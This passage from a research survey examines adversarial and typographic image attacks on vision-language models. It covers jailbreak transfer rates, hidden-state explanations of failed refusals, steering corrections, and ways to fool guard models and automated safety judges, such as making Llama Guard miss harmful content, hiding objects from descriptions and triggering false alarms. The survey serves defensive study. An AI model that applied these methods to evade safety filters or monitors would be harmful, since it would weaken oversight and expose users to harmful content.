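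Newer models were not consistently more robust. Zhao and colleagues also ran the original 2025 attack, which had scored 95% on GPT-4o and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their tests, it scored 40% on both GPT-6 models and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two papers used different judges, so small differences between their scores mean little, but these changes are large and go in opposite directions.

Models that reason before answering were no safer. The original attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1, and the improved one succeeded 98% of the time on o3. Sometimes o3 detected suspicious marks in the image but still described the picture the attacker had chosen. Detecting the marks does not restore what the original picture showed, and the model can reason only from the visual information it receives.

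Reducing the perturbation budget to 4/255 made much more difference. The original attack's success rate fell to 26% on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhao and colleagues report that all the attacks they tested, including their own, were still weak at this budget on the GPT-6 models.

Failed attacks could still disturb a model. Li and colleagues examined failures of three earlier methods and found that models often gave vague descriptions of the images, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". On Gemini 2.0, between 45% and 76% of the failures produced such descriptions, depending on the method. A study that counted every changed answer as a success would have included many of these failures.

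The researchers asked for descriptions, and the models described what they had wrongly perceived, without having to break any rule. This probably explains why misdescription transfers more easily than a jailbreak. Separately trained vision encoders learn to recognise many of the same objects, so a perturbation that makes several open encoders recognise a cake may well do the same to a commercial one. A jailbreak computed from gradients has to disrupt a particular language model's refusal behaviour, and an image's effect on that behaviour varies much more from model to model.

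Misdescription can still cause harm, for example if an assistant relies on a doctored product photograph or medical scan. It could also contribute to a jailbreak if an attacker disguised a harmful picture as a harmless one, as Shayegani and colleagues did. On a commercial model, this would work only if the disguise transferred to that model and the model also failed to refuse the harmful picture. The success rates for misdescription measure only whether the disguise transfers.

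### Readable text needs no transfer

Typographic attacks avoid the problem of transfer, because any model that can read an image can read the words in it. Cui and colleagues tested one such attack, FigStep, on 315 harmful requests. It succeeded 66.54% of the time on the five models that their own image had not been made for. On the same models, their own attack succeeded 71.05% of the time, and the requests without an attack succeeded 40.57%.

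Results varied widely between models. FigStep did better than the computed image on two of the five, by 22 points on GLM-4.1V and by five on Kimi-VL. On LLaVA-1.6, it reduced the success rate from 80.32% to 47.94%, perhaps because the model misread the text or because the request worked better when stated openly. FigStep needs a new image for every request, but any program that can draw text can produce one. Computing gradients therefore gave an attacker without access to the target a fairly small advantage on these models.

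Gradients may compare more favourably with typography on current models, many of which refuse typographic requests about as often as typed ones. A filter that reads text in images can also catch a typographic attack, but a computed image may contain no words for it to find. The two kinds of attack can overlap, however. The restrictions that helped Cui and colleagues' image to transfer also produced letter-like patterns in it. The researchers suggest that many models respond to such patterns because these models have all learned to read text in images.

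### Risk to small models

*FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026), a university news article, presents image attacks as a risk to small businesses. It describes JaiLIP, a method from Hadi Amini and Md Jueal Mia at Florida International University that makes small changes to a picture so that a model is more likely to give a harmful answer. In tests, an altered picture of a traffic light led BLIP-2, an open model, to explain how to run a red light without getting a ticket. Overall, the altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers.

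The article does not give the starting rate, so the doubling could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. BLIP-2 is also an early model, from 2023, and the article describes laboratory tests, not an attack on a business. The result still shows that altered images can affect BLIP-2, although Liu and Lao's had no measurable effect on it.

Zimmerman reports that Amini advises businesses to limit the sensitive information they give to AI systems, restrict who can use them and examine their security measures before deployment. The advice is sensible because attackers can download open models, a reason the article does not discuss. If a business runs an unmodified open model, an attacker can compute an image on an exact copy and does not need transfer. If the business has trained the model further on its own data, the attacker's copy is similar but not identical. Tests by Schaeffer and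 colleagues suggest that an image made on such a copy may still work in part, but becomes less effective the longer the business has trained its version.

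## Measurements of what changes inside the model

Success rates measure how often an image gets past a model's refusals, but not how. Researchers with full access to a model can look for the cause in its hidden states, the vectors that each layer of the language model computes for every token. Most of the studies below use the hidden state of the last input token, because the model uses it to predict the first word of its answer. They measure how that state differs with and without an image.

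This work has produced two explanations. The first is misperception, in which an image makes the model detect less harm in a harmful request, so it treats the request like a harmless one. Developers would then need to improve how models detect harm in inputs with images. The second is failed refusal, in which the model still detects the harm but answers anyway. In that case, the weak point is the step from detection to refusal.

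### Evidence for misperception

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, collected harmful and harmless requests with pictures, and made a text-only version of each by replacing the picture with a caption. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from a hidden state whether a request is harmful. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, probes trained and tested on the text versions were about 90% accurate, while those trained and tested on the picture versions were only about 65% accurate, not much better than guessing.

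When the researchers trained probes on text and tested them on pictures, the probes tended to label requests safe, including about 95% of the harmless ones and about 70% of the harmful ones. Zou and colleagues then compared the change in the hidden state when a picture replaced its caption with the difference in the hidden state between harmful and harmless text. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed.

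*The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) gave the misperception explanation earlier, but it also reports that simple safety instructions protected models surprisingly well on the usual test sets. Either models could often detect the harm when told to look for it, or the instructions just made them refuse more requests of every kind. Zou and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility, as one such instruction moved the hidden states of both harmful and harmless requests towards the harmful side in most layers.

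### Evidence for failed refusal

Wei and colleagues object that the misperception explanation comes from tests that changed the wording as well as the image. Those tests replaced harmful words with harmless ones, as HADES does in its hiding stage, so an attack may have succeeded because of the new wording rather than the image. Images also convey some harms much better than others. An image can easily show a bomb, but not fraud or a violation of privacy, so the model may not understand what the user is asking for in those cases.

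Poor image understanding is a serious problem for the probe results. A probe cannot detect harm in a hidden state if the model did not interpret the picture correctly, whereas the caption may have stated the danger outright. Differences in wording are a less serious problem, because Zou and colleagues kept the typed request the same in both versions and replaced only the picture. When they attached a blank image to harmful text-only requests, the hidden states still moved towards the safe side.

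Wei and colleagues avoided both problems by keeping the text openly harmful. They recorded the hidden states of LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and InternVL-Chat for 3,000 harmless inputs and 7,290 harmful ones, and divided the harmful inputs into those the model refused and those it answered, which they called jailbroken. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. The harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs formed three clusters. The main direction separated harmless from harmful inputs, and the next separated refused from jailbroken ones. Linear probes distinguished the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers.

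The jailbroken inputs should have been close to the harmless ones if an image made harmful requests look harmless, but they were not. This does not prove that the models recognised harm. The harmless inputs were ordinary questions about pictures, while the harmful ones asked for help with crimes and other dangerous acts, so a probe could have separated them by subject or phrasing. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that a probe trained on harmful and harmless content may learn to detect things like weapons instead of the model's safety mechanism. A difference between refused and jailbroken inputs is also unsurprising, because the last token's state largely determines how the answer begins.

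Wei and colleagues also cite the safety warnings in many harmful answers as evidence that the models recognised the harmful content. A model that had misperceived the request would be unlikely to explain how to break into a device and add that this is illegal. However, the researchers counted warnings by searching for set phrases, including general ones such as "please note that" and "it is essential to". In their sample answer, "it is essential to" introduces advice on avoiding detection. That answer also contains a real warning, but others with these phrases may not, so the count probably overstates how often the models gave one.

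The two explanations may apply to different attacks. A model can hardly miss the harm in an openly harmful sentence, but it may well miss harm that only a picture conveys. *V-DEAL* (2026) studied harmful videos and found evidence of failed refusal even when the harm was visual. The videos affected the models' internal refusal signals, but apparently not strongly enough to make refusals reliable. The pattern varied between models.

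### Calculating the shift

To measure how far an image moves a model from refusing to answering, Wei and colleagues first define a jailbreak direction:

d = (μ_jail − μ_ref) / ‖μ_jail − μ_ref‖

Here μ_jail is the average hidden state of harmful inputs that the model answered, and μ_ref is the average for those it refused. Dividing by the distance between them gives d a length of 1. The jailbreak-related shift is the part of the image's effect that lies along this direction:

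s = (h(image, text) − h(text)) · d

The hidden state h(image, text) is for the full input, and h(text) is for the same text without the image. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose d = (0, 1), the state with text only is (1, 0.5), and the state with the image is (3, 3.5). The image has changed the state by (2, 3), so

s = 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3

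To remove this shift, the researchers subtract s × d = (0, 3) from the state with the image, which gives (3, 0.5). This returns the second number to its text-only value and keeps the first at 3, preserving any information the first number contains about the picture.

A large s may only mean that the image changed the model's state a lot overall. Wei and colleagues therefore divide s by the length of the whole change, which in the example gives 3/√13 ≈ 0.83. The result tended to be above 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and below 0.1 for harmless ones. They correct a state only when this value is above 0.2, so they leave most harmless inputs unchanged.

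### Removing the shift as a causal test

To test whether the shift causes jailbreaks or only accompanies them, Wei and colleagues changed LLaVA-1.5's hidden states while keeping the picture, the text and the model's weights the same. On HADES requests with openly harmful text, the attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 46.2% when they removed half of the shift, and to 12.4% when they removed all of it. Removing a component of the same size in a random direction left the rate at 84.2%.

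The researchers also tested the reverse, adding a shift typical of successful jailbreaks to harmful requests that the model had refused. The model then answered 79.9% of them, compared with 1.6% when the researchers added a random shift of the same size.

These experiments are strong evidence that the direction d affects refusals in LLaVA-1.5, but weaker evidence that jailbreaks work because the model recognises the harm and fails to refuse. Wei and colleagues defined d by the outcome, so moving a state along it should change refusals whether or not the model had recognised the harm. Requests that the model misperceived would also be counted among the jailbroken inputs.

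Two earlier methods also subtract part of what an image adds. Zou and colleagues remove the part that lies along the direction from harmful to harmless text. Liu, Shang and colleagues subtract the whole change that a blank image causes (*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, 2024). In the example above, suppose a blank image moves the text-only state from (1, 0.5) to (2, 2.5), a change of (1, 2). Subtracting that from (3, 3.5) gives (2, 1.5). This method also changes the first number, so it may remove useful information about the picture.

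The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on LLaVA-1.5-7B, as each team reported for its own method.

| Study | Test | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | HADES, openly harmful text | 84.9 | 12.4 |
| Wei and colleagues | HADES, harmless text | 67.0 | 35.3 |
| Wei and colleagues | HADES with gradient images | 76.1 | 11.3 |
| Zou and colleagues | MM-SafetyBench, pictures with words | 70.5 | 43.6 |
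| Zou and colleagues | FigStep | 62.4 | 8.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | VLSafe, harmful text with harmless photographs | 61.5 | 3.2 |

All three teams report little loss of ordinary performance on this model. With Wei's correction, accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of school science questions, stayed at 64.0%. The score on MM-Vet, a broader test, fell from 32.1 to 31.6. With Zou's correction, the MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 30.4. Liu and colleagues' method lowered ScienceQA accuracy from 68.0% to 66.1%.

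The 43.6% in the table combines two very different results. Zou and colleagues give separate figures for eight of MM-SafetyBench's 13 topics, including fraud and malware, and on those the correction cut the average success rate from 53% to 10%. If the overall figure is a simple average over topics, the rate on the other five stayed at about 97%. LLaVA-1.5 answered most requests on those five even as plain text, so there were few refusals to restore. The researchers also counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, including any harmless ones.

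### Problems with the corrections

Other teams could not reproduce the best of these results. When Wei and colleagues applied Liu's method to LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate on HADES fell only from 84.9% to 74.5%, and accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 64.0% to 45.2%. When Yang and colleagues tried it on a version of the same model, the average rate of unsafe answers over seven tests fell from 50.4% to 45.2%, but the rate on FigStep rose slightly.

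The choice of pictures may explain part of this disagreement. The photographs in VLSafe are harmless and the user's question can be answered without them, so they may affect the model much as a blank image does. HADES uses harmful, relevant pictures, which could have effects that remain after subtracting the change caused by a blank image.

Wei and colleagues also tested Zou's method, which in effect compares the two explanations. With openly harmful text from MM-SafetyBench, Zou's correction lowered the attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 from 81.4% to 45.7%, and Wei's lowered it to 11.7%. Zou's method had an advantage because its direction was computed partly from MM-SafetyBench examples, while Wei's came from HADES. The result favours the failed-refusal explanation, at least for openly harmful text. But Wei's direction also had an advantage, because it was computed from the model's own refusals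 and harmful answers, the same behaviours the test measures.

A direction computed from only 50 refused and 50 jailbroken HADES examples might be specific to that dataset. Wei and colleagues checked this by computing directions from two other test sets. These directions gave success rates of 13.2% and 13.6% on HADES, close to the 12.4% from the original direction. A direction computed from one HADES topic, such as self-harm, also worked on the other four. The direction is therefore not specific to HADES, although all three test sets use similar kinds of generated pictures and typographic images.

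The corrections seem to make models safer with an image than they are with text only. On a set of jailbreak prompts collected mostly from the internet, Liu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers 12.7% of the time with text only and 21.5% with an image. After correction, the rate with an image fell to 4.6%. On Zou's eight topics, the average unsafe rate was about 22% with text only, 53% with an image and 10% after correction. The caption that Zou's method uses for comparison may explain some of this, because it can describe a danger that is vague in the original request.

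A correction that goes past the text-only level may also make a model refuse harmless requests. Tests such as ScienceQA would hardly detect this, because few models would refuse a school science question. Zou and colleagues found that the share of harmless inputs that models classified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points, but those inputs were also ordinary questions. A better test would use harmless requests that sound risky, like those Zhang and colleagues used to measure the effect of a blank image.

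### Results on newer models

Much of this evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5 and close relatives such as ShareGPT4V, which is also built on Vicuna. Wei and colleagues also tested three Qwen models, but on the newest, Qwen3-VL-8B, the correction lowered the attack success rate on HADES only from 2.4% to 0.9%, which is too small a change to show much about the cause.

Zhang and colleagues studied newer models in more detail. These language models process their input from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and those before it. When an image comes after the request, the hidden states of the request's tokens are therefore the same as with no image. A blank image in that position still clearly changed how readily the model refused in 14 of 19 settings, so it can affect refusals without changing how the model first processes the request.

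The researchers next blocked attention from later tokens to the image. Attention is the operation that updates a token's hidden state using the states of earlier tokens. A blank image had lowered MiMo-VL's refusal rate on harmful requests from 93.9% to 67.9%, and blocking attention to the image raised it to 96.0%. The block also reversed most of the image's effect on Qwen3-VL-8B and part of it on two versions of LLaVA-1.5.

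These results fit failed refusal better than misperception, because the image acts on the last steps before the answer. Zhang and colleagues do not claim this, and their experiment does not rule out misperception. The later tokens draw on both the request and the image, so the model could still treat the request as safer at that stage.

A blank image makes some models stricter, including Qwen3-VL-8B, whereas both explanations are for images making models less strict. The image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals of 100 harmless requests from 44 to 81. Adding the average change it caused in the hidden state to text-only requests raised refusals to 65, and removing that change from requests with an image lowered them to 64. Random changes of the same size had no clear effect. As with LLaVA-1.5, changing the hidden state directly affected refusals.

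The hidden state of the last input token does not fully capture how an image affects refusals. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly this state signalled an upcoming refusal in five models. In three, the image shifted the signal and the refusal rate in the same direction. In Kimi-VL and one version of LLaVA-1.5, the image clearly changed the refusal rate but hardly moved the signal. A correction that acts only on this signal would probably miss such an effect.

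Li, Zhang and colleagues searched ten models for individual neurons that make refusals of harmful text more likely, and found 48 to 130 per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate for openly harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points. A similar search using harmful pictures paired with a neutral question found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new images.

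Disabling the neurons found with text also lowered the refusal rate for harmful pictures paired with a neutral question, by about 20 points on average. Refusals of pictures therefore seem to depend partly on the same mechanism as refusals of text. But in some models, these neurons mainly controlled the stock wording of refusals, and the models still declined in other words. Li, Zhang and colleagues also caution that they searched only the language model, so they could have missed safety mechanisms in the vision encoder or the connector.

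### The gap between images and text

The studies of hidden states do not explain why images shift them. Liu and colleagues suspect that images do so because the vision encoder and the language model are trained separately, and the language model learned from text to refuse harmful requests. In three models, they found that the hidden states for text-only inputs and for inputs with images formed separate clusters, even when the image was blank.

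This difference between image and text representations is often called the modality gap. Yang and colleagues found a correlation between its size and the rate of unsafe answers in finished models, but it is based on only five models. With so few, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong almost one time in five. Yang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.93 between the gap's size before and after the final stage of training, so the gap seems to arise early and persist.

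Their training experiment is better evidence than the correlation because it changed the gap directly. In LLaVA-1.5, the distance between image and text vectors was more than 30 times the distance between text vectors. Penalising the distance between image and text vectors helped most with openly harmful requests paired with harmful photographs, where unsafe answers fell from 68.3% to 52.0%. It barely changed the rate for FigStep, which went from 59.0% to 58.8%. Narrowing the gap may help a model keep refusing harmful text when an image is present, but do little when the harmful request itself is in the image.

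Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, studied the gap on a larger scale but did not examine its effect on safety. They trained 37 versions of LLaVA that differed only in how the vision encoder had been trained. They measured cross-modal alignment by checking whether the encoder and the language model represented the same things as similar. Better-aligned versions scored higher on four tests of simple visual tasks, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken. On two tests of visual reasoning, the correlation between alignment and score was close to zero, so better alignment was not just a sign of a better model overall.

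In another experiment, the researchers trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 without any paired examples of certain objects, such as pizzas and umbrellas. The vision encoder and the language model had each already learned about these objects. The combined model named them in 21.5% of test pictures, compared with 87.3% after training on the full data. Refusals might fail to carry over from text to images in a similar way, but the researchers did not test this.

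Gideoni and colleagues argue that making models larger will not by itself close the gap, because pictures and text contain different information. A caption that calls a wall green, for example, does not give the exact shade. They have not shown that closing the gap would fix the failures they studied.

### Ordinary pictures and optimised noise

Most of these measurements used blank, ordinary, generated or typographic images, not perturbations computed from gradients. The HADES gradient condition is an exception, and Wei's correction greatly lowered attack success there too. But those inputs also contained the harmful picture and the typographic word, which were often enough for the attack to succeed without a gradient image. The correction may have worked by cancelling the effect of the picture and the word, so little can be concluded about the gradient image itself.

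The same problem affects the tests by Yang and colleagues. LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers to 59.1% of requests with a gradient-made image and 68.3% of requests with a harmful photograph. The gap-narrowing method reduced the rate for gradient-made images to 48.0%, so it helps with those images too, but this result doesn't show that they work by a different mechanism from photographs.

Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) found in *Seeing No Evil* that an optimised image perturbation can reduce a model's attention to its safety instructions.

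## Tests of guard models and automated judges

Most guard models, and most of the judges that researchers use to count successful attacks, are language models or vision-language models. An adversarial image may therefore mislead them as it misleads a chatbot.

### How a guard model reaches a decision

A guard model receives a written policy that lists the kinds of harm to look for, followed by the user's text and image. If it runs after the main model, it also receives that model's answer. Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories of harm it has found.

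If u and s are the logarithms of the probabilities that the guard gives to "unsafe" and "safe", its confidence that the material is unsafe is

p = eᵘ / (eᵘ + eˢ)

Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) uses a version of this formula, with "yes" and "no" as answers to whether an image breaks a policy. Operators can then choose how high p must be before they block an image. If u is 2 greater than s, p is about 0.88. An attacker who lowers that difference by 4 brings p down to about 0.12.

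The guard computes u and s from the pixels through differentiable operations, so an attacker who has the guard's weights can use projected gradient descent to lower u − s. In one respect this is easier than attacking a chatbot, because the attacker needs to change only one word of output rather than obtain a whole harmful answer.

*UnsafeBench* (2024) tested several image classifiers on adversarial versions of images they had classified correctly. Conventional classifiers still labelled only about 29% to 51% of these correctly, while classifiers built on vision-language models did best.

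### Meta's test of Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi and colleagues measured how often an attacker with full access could make Llama Guard 3 Vision label harmful content as safe. They altered the images in 100 harmful conversations and tested the guard as both an input check and an output check. The attacker also knew the harmful answer, which a real attacker would not normally see because the filter would hide it. The table shows the percentage of harmful content that the guard missed.

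| Perturbation budget | Input check | Output check |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21 | 6 |
| 8/255 | 70 | 22 |
| 128/255 | 82 | 27 |
| 255/255 (no effective limit) | 82 | 27 |

A change that most people would not notice made the input check miss 70 of the 100 harmful prompts instead of 21. The output check was much more robust, probably because the main evidence of harm is in the answer's text, which the attacker cannot edit.

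Results from a separate set of 100 text-only conversations support this explanation. When Chi and colleagues added an optimised string of text to the user's prompt, the miss rate rose from 4% to 72% for the input check but only from 16% to 30% for the output check. When they put the string in the answer itself, the output check missed 75%. The output check is therefore robust only when the attacker has little control over the exact wording of the answer.

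The experiment measured whether the guard let harmful content through, not whether the main model would then comply. In a real system the altered image also reaches the main model, which may misread it or refuse the request.

The guard also missed harmful content when it was not under attack, catching 62.3% of harmful prompts and 91.6% of harmful answers on Meta's full internal test. Chi and colleagues say its main purpose is to improve safety in ordinary use, and they do not present it as a complete defence against attackers. They recommend running both checks, training the guard on adversarial examples, and adding a text-only filter. For safety-critical applications, they suggest limiting the use of images.

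### What newer guard models report

In the model card for *Llama Guard 4 12B*, released in 2025, Meta warns that attacks may bypass the guard but gives no measurements of its robustness to altered images. When checking answers in conversations with one image, Llama Guard 4 caught 41% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless ones. Meta reports that this detection rate is ten percentage points higher than that of Llama Guard 3 Vision, which implies 31% for the older model. About five months earlier, Meta had reported 91.6% for the older model. The two internal tests must have differed greatly, and the later one gave every category of harm equal weight, so neither figure reliably predicts how a guard will perform elsewhere.

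*ShieldGemma 2* uses the word "adversarial" for borderline training images that Google generated and that an earlier guard had tended to misclassify, not for images with computed perturbations. Adding these images to the training data improved the detection of dangerous and violent images. The model is not designed to detect harm that arises from combining a picture with the words shown in it, which limits its use against attacks such as HADES.

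NVIDIA's guard model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026), is considerably more accurate on standard tests. The table gives the F1 score for harmful prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of warnings that were correct, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Model | VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.35 | 0.48 |
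| Llama Guard 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3 4B, with no guard training | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 0.90 | 0.71 |

A small general model with no special training for the task did about as well as Llama Guard 4, or better. This may be partly because Meta trained its guards on a different definition of harm. Singh and colleagues evaluated six capabilities, including accuracy, languages and speed, but not robustness to gradient attacks. A guard could therefore score better on these tests and still have the weakness that Chi and colleagues measured.

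Accuracy on ordinary images does not show that a commercial image-moderation service is robust to adversarial ones. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) tested three such services and concluded that operators should use them as one layer among several.

### False alarms as an attack

Chi and colleagues considered the opposite attack, making the guard flag a harmless conversation as unsafe, but wrote that this "does not seem to be a useful goal". Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a use for it in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*. An attacker could post altered photographs of ordinary scenes online, where other people would download them and include them in legitimate requests. The guard would block those requests, and the users would not know why.

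The researchers had full access to four open guard models and altered harmless pictures from two collections, TextVQA and VQAv2. The changes made the guards more likely to output "unsafe" and moved each picture's representation towards those of many unsafe images. Llama Guard 3 Vision wrongly flagged 75.0% of the altered TextVQA pictures and 78.0% of the altered VQAv2 pictures when they were shown without text. The researchers had selected only pictures that this guard considered safe before they were altered.

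Shi and colleagues also tested the attack with realistic requests that they had not used to make the pictures, because an attacker could not predict the requests. The success rates on Llama Guard 3 Vision were 82.8% and 84.3% at a budget of 16/255. They could also choose the false accusation, making the guard label harmless pictures as violent crime 80.6% of the time and as sex-related crime 79.8% of the time. A false accusation of this kind could have worse consequences for a user than a blocked request, especially on a service that suspends accounts automatically.

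Shi and colleagues' own measurements cast some doubt on their claim that the changes are imperceptible. They used LPIPS, a measure of visible difference on which identical images score 0. The altered images averaged 0.21 at 8/255 and 0.31 at 16/255. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2026) presents two sets of images with scores of 0.32 and 0.34 as examples of poor visual quality. The studies used different images, so this is only a rough comparison.

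False alarms matter even without an attacker, because harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. At the rates Meta reported for Llama Guard 3 Vision's input check, the guard would catch about 62 harmful requests and block about 5,200 harmless ones, or about 84 false alarms for every correct one. At the rates for the output check, it would catch about 92 harmful requests and block about 1,600 harmless ones. Ordinary traffic may contain fewer difficult cases than Meta's test did, which would lower the ratio.

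An operator who faces too many complaints can switch the filter off or raise the threshold for blocking, which makes the guard miss more harmful requests. An attack that produces only false alarms could therefore make it easier for harmful content to get through.

The attacker needs the guard's weights, and pictures made for one guard caused false alarms on the other three only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. The attack also affects only people who use the altered pictures. Shi and colleagues showed that individual pictures can trigger a guard reliably, but not that an attacker could spread enough of them to disrupt a whole service. But compressing the pictures, as many websites do automatically, reduced the attack's success rate only from 78.4% to 71.2%.

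### Hiding an object from a description

Some moderation systems could rely on a vision-language model's description of a picture instead of a safe or unsafe label. An attacker could defeat such a system by making the model leave one object out of its description. Guesmi and Shafique tested this kind of concealment on LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, using ordinary photographs. With full access, they altered each photograph so that the vision encoder's vectors for the chosen object resembled those for the background.

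The object's name disappeared from 89% to 98% of the descriptions, depending on the model and the set of photographs. Between 77% and 86% of the other objects stayed in the description. An earlier method, which blocks the signal from the region around the object, hid the object 80% to 98% of the time but preserved only 42% to 62% of the other objects.

An attack is harder to recognise when the model's description is mostly right. When researchers block or blur a region of a picture, the model often describes something that is not there, such as a dog in a photograph of chickens. A human reviewer comparing the description with the picture would probably notice that mistake, but might overlook a missing object if the others were described correctly.

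The success rate needs some caution because it measures only whether the object's name is gone from the model's answer. A synonym or a different wrong answer would also count as concealment. In one example, the model named a sea urchin instead of the hidden object. The perturbation budget was also large, at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 (51/255), although two measures of visual similarity suggest that the pictures stayed close to the originals.

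The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that the new method causes fewer invented objects. In 23 of the 24 results for attacked images, the share of original objects preserved and the share of objects invented add up to exactly 1. The paper defines these as shares of two different descriptions, so they should not normally add up to 1. The figures for invented objects may therefore provide no information beyond the figures for preserved ones.

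Guesmi and Shafique present concealment partly as a way to protect privacy, for example by hiding sensitive details from AI systems but not from people. The same property would help someone get a picture of a prohibited item past an automated check. They did not test prohibited items or a moderation system, so their rates do not measure how often this would work. Their results do show that a description can be accurate about most of a picture and still omit the part a moderator needs.

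### When the judge is wrong

Researchers depend on automated judges to measure most attack success rates. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether altered images could deceive vision-language models that rate pictures for quality or safety. For the safety test, they altered 750 unsafe images from HADES, within a budget of 8/255, so that the judge would rate them as safer. The table shows average safety scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for two judge models and five ways of asking for a rating.

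| How the judge rates the image | LLaVA-1.5, before | LLaVA-1.5, after | Qwen2.5-VL, before | Qwen2.5-VL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several general questions | 40.1 | 64.8 | 32.1 | 60.2 |
| One question about harmful content | 62.3 | 83.4 | 46.5 | 86.2 |
| A policy split into conditions | 59.6 | 60.6 | 81.8 | 98.7 |
| A short request for a score | 78.1 | 80.3 | 27.9 | 83.3 |
| A detailed safety policy | 71.3 | 77.2 | 11.2 | 54.9 |

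The attack raised the score in every case, by up to 55 points. Random noise changed Qwen2.5-VL's scores by about five points at most, so lower image quality alone does not explain the large increases. LLaVA-1.5's scores had less room to rise on two of the methods because it already rated these unsafe images as fairly safe.

Altered images also deceived some evaluators that the attacker had not used to make them. The score from PerspectiveVision, a safety evaluator trained from LLaVA, rose from 26.5 to 60.7, and the score from LLaVA-Reward, trained from Qwen2.5-VL, rose from 34.8 to 61.7. But GPT-5's average quality scores rose by less than one point. The researchers describe this as successful deception, but random noise alone changed some of Qwen2.5-VL's quality scores by 0.8 points, so such a small increase is weak evidence that the attack transferred.

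These judges rated pictures, but the judges used to calculate attack success rates usually read the main model's answers. In *SmoothGuard* (2025), for example, an attack counts as successful if a text-only version of Llama Guard labels the answer unsafe. Altered pixels cannot directly mislead a judge that sees only text, though it may still make mistakes about the text. The risk of being misled is greater when the judge also receives the altered image, particularly if it shares a base model with the system under attack. Researchers can reduce that risk by giving the judge the original image.

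A judge's errors change the reported success rate in a predictable way. Let r be the true share of successful attacks, m the share of harmful answers that the judge misses, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is

r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × f

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 80%. With the miss and false-alarm rates that Meta found for Llama Guard 3 Vision's output check, the measured rate would be 76%. If altered images raised the judge's miss rate from 6% to 22%, the measured rate would fall to 63%. Someone testing a defence could mistake that 13-point drop for an improvement in the main model's safety.

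A judge's ordinary errors can distort results more than deception does. A judge with the error rates given on Llama Guard 4's model card would report a success rate of about 35% for an attack that actually succeeds 80% of the time, and about 10% for one that succeeds 2% of the time. Nearly all the reported successes of the weaker attack would be false alarms. A check that compares only overall success rates, like the one used to validate the HADES judge, can miss such errors.

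### When several filters help

Developers often add a second filter because a harmful request then has to get past both. If the first misses a share m₁ of harmful requests and the second a share m₂, and their failures are independent, both miss

m₁ × m₂

In Meta's test at 8/255, the input check missed 70% and the output check 22%. Chi and colleagues reported these rates separately, so the combined miss rate is unknown. It would be about 15% if the two checks failed independently. If they tended to fail on the same conversations, it could be as high as 22%, in which case the input check would add nothing.

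The cost of a correlation can be large. Suppose two filters each miss a share m, and their failures have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. Both filters miss

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Two filters that each miss 20% of harmful content will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 12% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Adding a filter also adds false alarms. At the rates in Meta's full test, the input check wrongly flags 5.2% of harmless conversations and the output check 1.6%, so together they would wrongly flag about 6.7% if those errors are independent.

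Guard models often share parts with each other or with the models they protect, so their failures are less likely to be independent. Meta states that Llama Guard 4 uses the same vision encoder as Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, the models it was designed to protect. ShieldGemma 2 and NVIDIA's guard come from different companies, but both are based on the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. An operator who combined them might get less protection than from two unrelated guards.

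The experiments on transfer partly support this concern. Wang, Pang and colleagues deceived evaluators built on the same base models as the ones they attacked. Shi and colleagues found that the false alarms they produced seldom carried over to other guards, which they attribute to differences between the vision encoders. However, the two studies used different attacks and measures, and neither isolated the encoder's effect by changing only the encoder.

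A shared encoder can help or hinder the attacker. If a change makes a weapon invisible to the encoder, the guard misses the weapon, but the main model cannot answer questions about it either. An attacker who needs the main model to understand the picture must find a change that affects the two models differently, which is harder when both receive the same vectors. An attacker who only wants to get a prohibited picture past a filter and in front of people does not face this difficulty.

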